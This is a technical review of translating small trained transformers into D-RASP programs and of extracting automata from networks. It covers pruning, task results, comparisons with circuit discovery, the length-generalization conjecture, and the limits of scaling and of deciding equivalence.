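- `project` computes a score for each possible next symbol, $p(i) = A\, v(i)$. The program adds up all such scores and applies a softmax, or a sigmoid if several next symbols can be correct.

A matrix between two `token` variables is easy to read because its entry in row `a` and column `b` is the score from an `a` to an earlier `b`. Suppose the matrix has ln 3 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so matching symbols score higher. At the end of the string `aba`, the three positions get weights of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, and averaging `token` with these weights gives 6/7 for `a` and 1/7 for `b`. Without a selector, all weights are equal and the average gives the symbol frequencies, 2/3 and 1/3.

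Trained attention heads produce unequal attention weights, such as 3/7 and 1/7, which cannot occur in the original RASP. D-RASP is still close to C-RASP, the counting dialect. Huang and colleagues prove that the two languages define the same functions if D-RASP omits `pos`, rounds its values to a fixed precision, and uses only logarithms of rational numbers (or minus infinity) as weights.

### The translation for one layer and one head

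In a transformer, every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. Its individual dimensions usually have no clear meaning. At the start, however, it is just the sum of two learned vectors,

$$x(i) = E\,\texttt{token}(i) + P\,\texttt{pos}(i),$$

where $E$ has a column for each symbol and $P$ a column for each position. The translation keeps `token` and `pos` as variables and moves the learned matrices into the operations.

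An attention head scores position $s$ from position $i$ by $x(i)^\top Q^\top K\, x(s)$, where $Q$ and $K$ are its query and key matrices. Substituting the sum for $x$ on both sides and multiplying out gives four terms, each of which is a `select` operation:

| Query | Key | Matrix | Example of what it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | `token` | $E^\top Q^\top K E$ | an `a` attends to earlier `b`s |
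| `token` | `pos` | $E^\top Q^\top K P$ | an `a` attends to the first position |
| `pos` | `token` | $P^\top Q^\top K E$ | the fifth position attends to `b`s |
| `pos` | `pos` | $P^\top Q^\top K P$ | each position attends to the one before it |

The four selectors add up to the head's original score, so `aggregate` reproduces its attention weights $a_{is}$ exactly. The head then averages the vectors $x(s)$ under these weights and multiplies the result by a matrix $V$. Since one can average before or after multiplying by a matrix, its output is

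$$V \sum_{s \le i} a_{is}\, x(s) = VE\, a_1(i) + VP\, a_2(i),$$

where $a_1$ is the weighted average of `token` and $a_2$ that of `pos`. The variable $a_1$ records which symbols the head attended to and in what proportion, and $a_2$ does the same for positions.

The feed-forward block takes the sum of all four terms so far and produces a vector $m(i)$. The output layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $U$, which the translation splits into one `project` for each variable. The complete program, leaving out bias terms, is:

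```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=E'Q'KE)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=E'Q'KP)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=P'Q'KE)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=P'Q'KP)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
p1 = project(inp=token, op=UE)
p2 = project(inp=pos,   op=UP)
p3 = project(inp=a1,    op=UVE)
p4 = project(inp=a2,    op=UVP)
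p5 = project(inp=m,     op=U)
prediction = softmax(p1+p2+p3+p4+p5)
```

The prime marks a transposed matrix. Only `m` still has the network's hidden dimensions. Every other variable has one entry per symbol or per position, so a person can read the matrices between these variables as tables with labelled rows and columns. For an alphabet of 26 letters, such a table fits on a page, but for GPT-2's vocabulary it would have 2.5 billion entries.

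Deeper networks repeat the construction. A head in the second layer averages every existing variable, including `a1`. Its average of `a1` is a new variable with the matrix $V_2 V_1 E$, which describes the symbols that the first head collected at the positions the second head attends to. Each variable thus corresponds to one path through the network, from the input or a feed-forward block through a series of heads. Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the residual stream is always a sum $\sum_k C_k v_k(i)$ over such variables, where $C_k$ is the product of the matrices along the path of $v_k$.

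The theorem holds for any GPT-2-style transformer with linear layer normalization, even an untrained one, so the existence of the long program is not evidence that the network has learned an algorithm. That evidence can come only from how much of the program one can remove.

### Making layer normalization linear

Before each block, GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by the standard deviation of its entries:

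$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)}\,\gamma + \beta .$$

The division is a problem for the translation because $\sigma(x)$ depends on the whole vector. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the vectors (1, −1) and (3, −3) both become (1, −1). Their sum, (4, −4), also becomes (1, −1), whereas a linear map would give (2, −2). One can therefore no longer treat the symbol and the position as separate terms, because the size of each depends on the other. The same is true of every path in later layers.

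Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing $\gamma/\sigma(x)$ with a constant has a negligible effect on the outputs. The normalization is then a linear map plus a constant, so one can absorb it into $Q$, $K$, $V$ and the feed-forward block.

Their evidence that this is reasonable comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which removed the division from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing one normalization at a time and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. On text filtered to resemble the fine-tuning data, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalization. However, the new models were overconfident, and the largest one failed so badly on a few unusual sequences that its average loss on unfiltered text was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

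This shows that transformers can learn to do without the division, but the translation needs a stronger result. Huang and colleagues keep the trained weights and fit only the constants, whereas Baroni and colleagues adjusted all the weights and report that removing every normalization at once broke the model beyond repair. GPT-2 itself would probably not satisfy Huang and colleagues' assumption, so one would have to decompile a fine-tuned version that behaves slightly differently.

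Huang and colleagues test the assumption directly on their own small networks. They linearize every normalization, begin pruning, and check whether any version still reaches a match accuracy of 90%. For five formal languages, including Tomita 4 and the brackets of depth three, the transformers worked well on longer strings but failed this test. The pipeline then stops because it has no program to simplify. Normalization may not be the only obstacle, since most of the failed networks still needed a large share of their connections when it was left in place.

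### Growth with depth

The exact translation grows rapidly with the number of layers. A network with one layer of four heads gives a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads each gives 16,201,616 lines. This growth follows from Huang and colleagues' counting rule. Each head adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, so four heads multiply the number of variables by five. The count also assumes that each feed-forward block has a separate function for each variable it reads, which then doubles the number of variables.

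| Layer | Variables before | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | Feed-forward lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The remaining lines are 20,000 projections, a bias and the prediction. Nearly all the lines are selectors, because every head compares every variable with every other. Even if the feed-forward blocks were kept whole, the four-layer program would have 331,700 lines.

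The number of lines in the program does not depend on the network's width, because all hidden dimensions are absorbed into the matrices. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually need a formula for every hidden dimension, and a single dimension rarely has meaning on its own.

### Pruning with trainable gates

Nobody could write out 16 million lines and test them one by one, so Huang and colleagues prune in three stages and unfold the program only as far as each stage requires:

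1. They prune connections between components, such as the connection from one head's output to another head's query. A network with four layers of four heads has only 532 of these. Cutting one removes every line whose path runs through it.
2. They unfold the surviving connections into paths and prune again.
3. They pair the surviving query paths with the surviving key paths, which gives individual `select` lines, and prune those.

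Cutting a connection requires replacing its signal with something else. Replacing it with zero can cause additional harm, because later parts of the network may never have received a zero there and may respond erratically. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use whichever constant harms the output least. Any constant removes all the information the signal carried about the input, so the remaining harm is a better measure of how much that information mattered. They tested this on GPT-2 with the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero and 33% as much as the component's average value.

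Huang and colleagues adopt this technique but use the same constant at all positions, so the pruned program does not depend on the length of the input. Li and Janson can choose a different constant for each position.

Each connection $e$ has a gate with a trainable probability $\theta_e$ of staying open. When the gate is open, the real signal passes, and when it is closed, the constant replaces it. During some training steps the gate passes a random mixture of the two, which shows in which direction to adjust $\theta_e$. Training minimizes

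$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\,\|\,\mathcal{M}_{\text{pruned}}(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e .$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's output distribution is from the original's, and the second is the expected number of open gates. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that is usually less faithful. Huang and colleagues try many values of $\lambda$ and choose the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%.

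The third stage handles constant queries and constant keys differently. If the key side of a selector is constant, the selector adds the same amount to the score of every position, and the softmax cancels it, so the line can be removed. If the query side is constant, the scores still differ between keys, so the line becomes a `select` that uses only the key.

Pruning can remove most of the 13-line program above. For example, a network that has learned to find the most frequent symbol needs only `a1` (without selectors), `p3` and the prediction.

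### Splitting and naming the operations

A short program can still contain operations that nobody understands. Feed-forward blocks are the hardest to understand, since each is a small neural network that may take several variables. During the second stage of pruning, Huang and colleagues try to replace such a block with a sum of single-input functions, $f(v_1, \dots, v_r) \approx f_1(v_1) + \dots + f_r(v_r)$. They train new small networks for $f_1, \dots, f_r$, so this part of the program no longer uses the original weights.

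Some functions cannot be split into a sum of single-input functions. For any such sum, $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ equals zero, but for the product of two inputs it equals one. A block that has to detect a combination of two symbols may therefore be hard to split, and Huang and colleagues leave such blocks whole. In their published programs, 88% of the feed-forward operations have a single input.

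They then look for a simple function to take the place of each block. The candidates for single inputs include leaving the vector unchanged, putting a 1 at its largest entry and 0 elsewhere, and sharpening it by raising its entries to a power and rescaling them. With a power of two, sharpening turns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into about (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). The test for a candidate $g$ is as follows:

1. Record the block's inputs $x$ and outputs $v$ at 20,000 positions.
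2. Compute $w = g(x)$ and find the matrix $C$ for which $Cw$ is closest to $v$.
3. Put $Cw$ in place of the block and measure the match accuracy.

If no candidate reaches 90%, the block stays as it is. Otherwise $w$ replaces $v$, and $C$ moves into the operations that used $v$, so `project(v, A)` becomes `project(w, AC)`. This removes the hidden dimensions that remained after the exact translation. If $x$ had one entry per symbol, $w$ usually does too.

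The matrices in `select` and `project` get a similar treatment. Huang and colleagues try to replace each with a named pattern, and choose the patterns for ordinary symbols separately from those for markers such as the start of the string. Some of the patterns for `select` are:

| Name in the program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `k==q` | attend where the key equals the query |
| `k==q-1` | attend where the key is one less than the query, such as the previous position |
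| `k==BOS` | attend to the marker at the start of the string |
| `uniform selection` | attend to everything equally |

They multiply the first three by 10,000, which makes the attention almost all-or-nothing. A named pattern is thus an idealized version of the learned matrix. They accept the pattern if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning. Because this test is relative, the finished program can end up below the original threshold. Average match accuracy was 95% both before and after the replacements, but one program fell from 92% to 80% and another from 94% to 86%.

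### What a person still has to do

Named patterns replaced only 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations. Further training pushes the entries of the other matrices towards zero and then towards whole numbers, as long as the program stays close to the network. A person then has to recognize the pattern in the resulting table.

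An unexplained feed-forward block requires more work. Its output is a vector of hidden dimensions, so Huang and colleagues follow it along the surviving path to the next-symbol scores and show sample inputs next to the symbols that each makes more or less likely. If the output goes to an attention head instead, they show which query-key pairs get high scores.

A common shortcut, the logit lens, multiplies a component's output directly by the output matrix $U$. This can mislead when the component acts mainly through a later head, because that head's matrix transforms the signal first. Following the path avoids this error unless a head mixes several positions between two unexplained blocks. In that case, the effect of each input is no longer well defined, and the software issues a warning.

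People also wrote the library of patterns. One candidate function applies only to binary alphabets and compares the amounts of `0` and `1`, which suits several of the tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest adding new functions after inspecting a block by hand. This is sensible, but the share of named operations then depends partly on how well users already understand the tasks.

### Comparison with circuit discovery

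The pruning stages borrow from circuit discovery, the most common way to study how a transformer performs a task. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, define a circuit as a minimal part of the model's computation graph that performs the task. In one example, GPT-2 should complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. These prompts all have the same number of tokens, so each position has the same role in every prompt. For more varied text, the researchers label stretches of words by role, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another.

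Other automatic methods ignore positions and include a connection either at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues show that this can distort the result, because a connection may help at one position and hurt at another, so its effects cancel when summed.

Huang and colleagues argue that circuits are tied to particular templates and input lengths, whereas a program applies to all inputs. When copying a string, for example, the network must find the next symbol by locating the current one in the original string, where it may be at any position. A circuit that distinguishes positions would need a connection to each one, so a longer string would need more connections. In D-RASP, a single `aggregate` covers every position, and its selector specifies which one to use.

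This argument is weaker against circuits that ignore positions, which the first stage of pruning produces. Such a circuit can apply at any length, but it shows only which heads and blocks matter. The later stages show what those heads and blocks compute. They also separate paths that a circuit would combine, since one connection between two heads can carry several D-RASP variables.

Circuit discovery can isolate one behaviour of a large model and ignore the rest, whereas a D-RASP program has to reproduce everything the network does on its input distribution. This is manageable for a small network trained on one task, but Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program. They leave the search for short programs inside such models to future work.

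## Which programs were recovered, and from which models

Huang and colleagues ran this procedure on small transformers, each trained on a single task. Eleven of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting numbers or copying a string, and the other 17 were regular languages, including the seven Tomita languages. The training strings had at most 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 150. The researchers started each training string at a random offset so that training also covered the later positions.

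For each task, they trained networks with all 108 combinations of five settings (one, two or four layers, one, two or four heads, three widths, two learning rates and two dropout rates). They kept the network that did best on longer strings, and for many tasks they also kept a few others for comparison. They define a network as generalizing in length if it gets at least 90% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols entirely right.

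### Results by task

For eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized and the researchers obtained a program. They obtained none for the other three. The table shows one network per task, with match accuracy for the finished program.

| Task | Network's accuracy on longest strings (%) | Lines in program | Match accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent bit | 100.0 | 3 | 100 |
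| Most frequent character | 98.4 | 3 | 99 |
| Sorting | 100.0 | 5 | 90 |
| More frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 97.9 | 7 | 97 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 99.1 | 7 | 94 |
| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 99.7 | 9 | 91 |
| Reversing, no symbol repeated | 99.6 | 9 | 98 |
| Counting up from one number to another | 99.3 | 11 | 86 |
| Parity | 63.2 | none | – |
| Copying with repeats | 0.0 | none | – |
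| Binary addition | 0.0 | none | – |

Two of the three failures are weak evidence about the effect of length, because the networks had not fully learned their tasks. Even at training lengths, the Parity network was right on only 93.9% of strings and the addition network on 50.0%. In the third, the program for counting up fell below 90% only when named patterns replaced its learned matrices.

For the regular languages, the networks had to predict the permitted next symbols after every prefix, and a string counted as wrong if any prediction was wrong. $D_k$ is the language of balanced brackets nested at most $k$ deep.

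| Outcome | Languages |
|---|---|
| Generalized, program found | Tomita 1, 2 and 7; $D_2$, $D_4$ and $D_{12}$; $(aa)^*$; $aa^*bb^*cc^*dd^*ee^*$; $\{a,b\}^*d\{b,c\}^*$ |
| Generalized, no program found | Tomita 4; $D_3$; $(aaaa)^*$; $(abab)^*$; $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ |
| Did not generalize, no program found | Tomita 3, 5 and 6 |

The nine programs match their networks on 98% to 100% of strings. However, the count of nine out of 14 depends on two borderline cases. The Tomita 3 network got 88.3% of the longest strings right, just too few to count as generalizing. Match accuracy for $D_{12}$ was slightly below 90% after the researchers made layer normalization linear, but they counted $D_{12}$ as a success because its accuracy rose above 90% during later pruning. With slightly different rules, the result would have been eight out of 15.

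All five failures among the generalizing networks happened at that same step. The failure on $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ agrees with the theory, because the language is equivalent to recalling the last bit written to a memory, which C-RASP cannot express. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network scored perfectly only because their random test strings were too easy.

The failure on $D_3$ is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues decompiled networks for $D_2$, $D_4$ and $D_{12}$, all of which count brackets, so a short program for $D_3$ certainly exists. Either the $D_3$ network computes the language in some other way or the method missed its program. They argue that requiring linear normalization does not limit their method in practice, because it excludes only networks that do not implement a short program anyway, but they have not shown this for $D_3$.

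Some of the successes are also less impressive than they sound. The program for Tomita 1, the strings of ones, is a single line that always predicts that a `1` may follow or the string may end. The program for Tomita 2 looks only at the current symbol. Both are perfect on valid strings, the only kind the networks saw, but neither would detect a violation. The machines without dead states that Adriaensen and Maene extracted have the same limitation.

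### Three programs line by line

The program for the most frequent character has three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
p1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(p1)
```

Suppose the string is `obro`. The network reads a start marker (BOS), the four letters and a separator (SEP), and must then output `o`. The first line has no selector, so it averages `token` equally over all six positions. This gives 2/6 for `o` and 1/6 each for `b`, `r`, BOS and SEP. The second line multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and gives the two markers a score of zero, so `o` scores about 3,333 and `b` and `r` about 1,667 each. The softmax then gives `o` practically all the probability. Setting the markers to zero matters when the string has only one letter, because BOS, SEP and the letter would otherwise tie. A one-layer network and a four-layer network both gave this program.

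The program for copying a string without repeated symbols needs two rounds of attention:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
p1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
p2 = project(op=b)
prediction = softmax(p1+p2)
```

The first two lines store at each position the token just before it. The next two look for a position whose stored token equals the current token, and fetch the token found there. In other words, the program finds where the current symbol occurred before and reads off what came next. At SEP there is a special rule, which looks for the position that follows BOS. For the input `1 3 4 2`, the steps are:

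| Current token | Position that `s2` selects | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | the `1`, which follows BOS | `1` |
| `1` | the `3`, which follows `1` | `3` |
| `3` | the `4`, which follows `3` | `4` |
| `4` | the `2`, which follows `4` | `2` |
| `2` | SEP, which follows `2` | end of string |

In the last step, `p1` gives no score to the marker it fetched, so the small constant `b` determines the output, and it favours ending the string. If the input contained a symbol twice, `s2` would select two positions and average the tokens there.

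Catherine Olsson and colleagues described this mechanism in 2022 under the name "induction head", and researchers have since found it in real language models. Earlier theoretical work had proposed it as the way a transformer could copy such strings, and here it was recovered automatically from trained weights. However, the published figures for this program are slightly inconsistent. The program copies practically every test string correctly but agrees with the network on only 94%, which would mean that the network fails on about 6% of strings. Yet the network's measured accuracy is at least 99% in every range of lengths.

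In the program for $D_4$, `a` is the opening bracket and `b` the closing one:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
m  = element_wise_op(a1)
p1 = project(inp=m, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(p1)
```

The first line again computes the share of each symbol so far. The second turns the shares into a score for each possible next step, and the sigmoid allows every step with a positive score. The table traces the program through BOS `a a b`, and its last row covers four open brackets.

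| Input so far | Shares of `a`, `b`, BOS | Score for `a` | Score for `b` | Score for ending | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0, 0, 1 | 270.4 | −95.6 | 246.6 | `a` or end |
| BOS `a` | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 52.3 | 17.9 | −20.8 | `a` or `b` |
| BOS `a a` | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 51.2 | 7.7 | −8.0 | `a` or `b` |
| BOS `a a b` | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 32.9 | 10.3 | −12.5 | `a` or `b` |
| BOS `a a a a` | 4/5, 0, 1/5 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 | `b` |

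After BOS `a a b`, one bracket is open, so `a` may open another or `b` may close it, but the string may not end. Huang and colleagues summarize the scores in three rules. The program allows `b` if there are more `a`s than `b`s so far, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal. It allows `a` if the difference is less than four times the number of BOS markers. There is exactly one BOS, so its share of the tokens equals that of a single bracket at the current length. The § in the RASP program for counting characters had the same purpose.

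The program counts symbols and compares the counts, whereas a DFA for the same language would move from one nesting level to the next. The rules also imply that the program would allow the invalid string `ba` to end, because its counts are equal.

The second line, which performs the comparison, is still a small neural network because no function in the library could replace it. Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules from its outputs on sample inputs. The program for $(aa)^*$ also relies on a neural network. It retrieves the position of BOS and passes this and the current position to a feed-forward block, which allows the string to end at every second position. The program does not show whether the block has learned a rule for even distances or memorized the pairs of positions.

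A simpler language does not always give a simpler program. The program for $D_2$ has nine lines, while the program for the more complex $D_4$ has four. The $D_2$ program's attention weights `a` and `b` unequally, and further terms in the output scores complement the comparison. The program still matched its network on every test string.

The sorting program is five lines long. Attention goes mainly to the smallest number in the input that is larger than the current one, and a feed-forward block sharpens the result so that one number clearly stands out. After the largest number, attention spreads out because it has no clear target, and the block converts this spread into a signal to stop.

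### The length-generalization conjecture

These experiments test an idea from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). Under its RASP-generalization conjecture, a transformer trained on short strings is likely to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only what transformers learn easily. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists addition, Parity and copying as tasks with no known RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues' networks failed on exactly these three tasks, though on copying only when symbols could repeat.

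*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved half of the conjecture under an idealized model of training. It showed that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs on every task that a program in an extended version of C-RASP can solve. The extension adds local relations between positions, such as one directly preceding another, and periodic ones, such as every third position. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) says the framework suggests but does not prove the other half, that transformers fail on tasks without such a program.

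Neither half describes what happens inside a trained network, which may solve a task by some other method even when a short program exists. Huang and colleagues found that most of their small networks that generalize do contain a short program. These programs use the kinds of positional information that the theorem assumes. Copying relies on the previous position, and the best program for three interleaved strings attends to every third position.

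The evidence is weaker for the opposite claim, that networks which fail on longer strings contain no short program, because the method may miss a program that exists. Most of the tasks were also already familiar, since they came from the earlier work on the conjecture, and three of the five researchers had helped develop the formal framework.

### Objections and replies

A match accuracy of 90% allows the program and the network to differ on one input in ten, and it is easy to reach when the network is nearly always right. Any correct copying program, whatever its method, would agree on about 99% of strings with a network that copies 99% of them correctly. The score therefore adds little evidence about the network's method. The way Huang and colleagues made the program is better evidence, because they removed parts of the network itself, although they also refitted or replaced some of the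 remaining parts. Mistakes shared by the program and the network would also be evidence, but such accurate networks make few mistakes.

Huang and colleagues measured agreement on random strings and did not search for counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues showed with their email network how much random tests can miss. Such tests may also have missed errors in the network for $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$, which made none on random strings, although earlier experiments had found that transformers struggle to learn this language perfectly. One could use the programs to design harder tests. For $D_4$, these could be long strings with exactly one bracket still open, where the shares of `a` and `b` are almost equal.

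Huang and colleagues selected networks for length generalization, not for how easily they could be decompiled, so the selection does not by itself create a link between the two. However, it does mean that their result, a program for all eight tasks on which a network generalized, describes the best of many networks rather than a typical one.

Huang and colleagues respond to the failures by arguing that one should not expect to decompile a network that does not generalize. They limit the method to networks that generalize and implement a RASP algorithm, and they regard failure on other networks as a finding about transformers. This is reasonable, but it risks making the claim impossible to refute, because one can always explain a failure by saying that the network contained no program.

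They did test one alternative explanation. A network that fails on long strings may behave erratically there, so no short program could match it at all lengths, even if it follows a simple algorithm on short strings. They took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but got at most 50.8% of the longest strings right, and required a match only on strings of up to 50 symbols. They could then decompile three of the six. For the other three, linear normalization still reduced match accuracy to nearly zero.

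So some networks that fail on long strings can have a short program that matches them on short strings, and the sharp division in the main results comes partly from requiring a match at all lengths. Huang and colleagues reply that such programs would not explain why the networks fail on longer strings, since the programs do not match the networks there. The other three networks support their broader, more cautiously worded conclusion that networks that generalize tend to be easier to interpret.

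### Variation between training runs

To see how much the results depend on chance, the researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, with the same settings but different random seeds. The table shows how many networks generalized, how many the researchers could decompile, and how many different programs they found.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
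| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no pair repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reversing | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the main results for algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues could decompile exactly the networks that generalized. At least six of the 80 networks here are exceptions. Three generalized but could not be decompiled into a program, and three could be decompiled but did not generalize.

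The results for counting up also support a doubt that *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raised about the conjecture. The paper argues that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists, because a large transformer with random initial weights will mix many computations chaotically. Only one of ten networks learned to generalize on the counting task, although a ten-line program can do most of it.

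For the simplest tasks, all ten networks gave the same program, even when pruning left different connections in place. The ten networks for the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections but gave one program, because the program does not depend on which head performs the computation. Reversing and the two copying tasks gave three or four programs each, which Huang and colleagues describe as similar. Among networks with the same connections, the learned matrices had average correlations of 0.67 for reversing and 0.94 for copying without repeated symbols.

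Pruning the same network repeatedly gave fairly consistent results. For ten of the 21 networks, every run that reached 90% match accuracy produced the published program. For 17 of the 21, every such run left a set of connections that either contained the published set or was contained in it.

Programs can also change during training. At step 3,300, one network that copied strings without repeated pairs used two comparisons, one matching the current token and the other matching the token before it. Their scores were added, so the position that met both conditions scored highest. The program agreed with the network on 99% of strings. By the end of training, the network's accuracy had hardly changed, but a feed-forward block now combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable with an entry for every possible triple. Huang and colleagues could no longer split this block into functions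 of one input, and the new program agreed with the network on only 91% of strings.

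## Whether query-based extraction scales to long contexts and large vocabularies

The computation needed to translate a transformer into D-RASP depends mainly on the network's depth. L* and related algorithms only query the network, so the computation they need depends on the size of the automaton they build and the number of symbols in its alphabet. The automata that Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered from trained transformers had alphabets of two to eight symbols, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

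### The cost of filling the table

To find each state's successor for every symbol, L* needs an entry in its observation table for every combination of state, symbol and test word (a suffix that heads a column). The accompanying table gives examples, assuming the network answers 1,000 queries per second.

| States | Test words | Symbols | Entries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 85 | 8 | 58,480 | 1 minute |
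| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 400,000 | 7 minutes |
| 86 | 85 | 50,257 | 367 million | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50,257 | 5.0 billion | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,257 | 50 billion | 1.6 years |

The first row is for Dyck-(4,3), the largest language that Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered. Their algorithm starts with the empty test word and adds another with each repair, and it made 84 repairs for this language. The number of test words tends to grow with the number of states, so the last row is more realistic than the one above it.

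Some entries refer to the same string, so the true number of queries is lower. Bhattamishra and colleagues keep the last 100,000 answers in memory to avoid repeating queries. They also point out that the network could answer many queries in one batch, because order does not matter while the algorithm fills the table. But the repairs must happen one after another, since each depends on the previous hypothesis.

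In the experiments, the algorithm became very slow at about 1,000 states. When a transformer was poorly trained, the automaton for its truncated support typically had thousands of states, and some runs had not finished after a day. The languages were synthetic, and the size of the alphabet did not cause the slowdown.

The automaton can be large even when the network has learned the language perfectly. A DFA for two types of bracket nested up to $k$ deep has $2^{k+1}$ states, because its state has to record which brackets are open and in what order. At a depth of nine, that is 1,024 states.

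The alphabet factor is easier to reduce. A single run of a language model gives the probability of every possible next token. If the sampling rule keeps only 50 of them, the other 50,207 all lead to the dead state, and the algorithm doesn't have to test them separately. For 1,000 states and 100 test words, this would reduce five billion entries to five million. Omit-Zero already saves queries this way, but it doesn't reduce the number of states.

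### Small transformers with huge automata

Copying is a simple task, but a DFA needs many states to do it. In a language that consists of the strings `w#w`, where `w` is a sequence of five different letters, the only valid continuation after `abcde#` is `abcde`, and after `abdce#` it is `abdce`. The DFA therefore needs a separate state for every possible sequence, or 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 7,893,600 states after the `#` alone. The copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered has seven lines, however long the sequence is.

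L* would also need almost as many test words as states. The row for `abcde#` contains "accept" only in the column `abcde`, so two such rows are identical until the table has a column for at least one of them. These rows alone would have about 60 trillion entries. A weighted automaton would not be smaller, because this block of the Hankel matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is also 7,893,600.

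A DFA needs 2.5 billion states to store two different tokens in order from GPT-2's vocabulary. Language models often repeat names and phrases from much earlier in a text, so a DFA that describes everything such a model does with a long context would be too large to build.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the gap can be far larger. For some languages, the smallest DFA is doubly exponentially larger than a hard-attention transformer, and even the smallest recurrent network is exponentially larger. Their construction begins with strings of numbered blocks, such as

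`0000a#0001b#0010c#` … `1111b#`

At each `#`, an attention head looks up the previous `#`, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. Another head checks that the two neighbouring letters are an allowed pair. With four-bit numbers, the shortest accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, 96 in total. With 20-bit numbers, it has about 23 million symbols, but the transformer needs only a few more components. A DFA that accepts any string accepts one with fewer symbols than the DFA has states, so a DFA for the 20-bit version needs more than 23 million states.

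Placing many such sequences one after another, like the rows of a grid, gives a doubly exponential gap. Attention can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the one directly above in the grid, and check that the rules allow the two to be stacked. With suitable rules, each row encodes one step of a machine that counts through all $2^n$-bit numbers. The shortest accepted string is then at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols long, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with $n$.

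Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions. Copying is the more worrying example because small transformers do learn it.

### Deciding whether a network and an automaton agree

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a proposed automaton matches the network for all recurrent language models with unlimited precision and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. The proof uses a PDFA over the single symbol `a`, which produces another `a` or ends the string, each with probability ½. It then constructs a network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, in its hidden values and makes the same predictions as the PDFA until the simulated machine halts. The network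 and the PDFA are therefore equivalent exactly if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. For the same reason, no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and PDFAs, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

Restricting the question to strings up to a given length makes it decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the restricted version is EXP-hard, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs.

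They also show that if the network's probabilities for all finite strings add up to one, as do the automaton's, one can find out whether any string's probability differs between them by more than some number $c$. The procedure lists strings until their total probability is at least $1-c$ under both models. No remaining string can then have a probability above $c$ under either model, so none can differ by more than $c$. However, nearly every long text has a probability far below any practical $c$, so this test ignores most of what a language model does with a long context.

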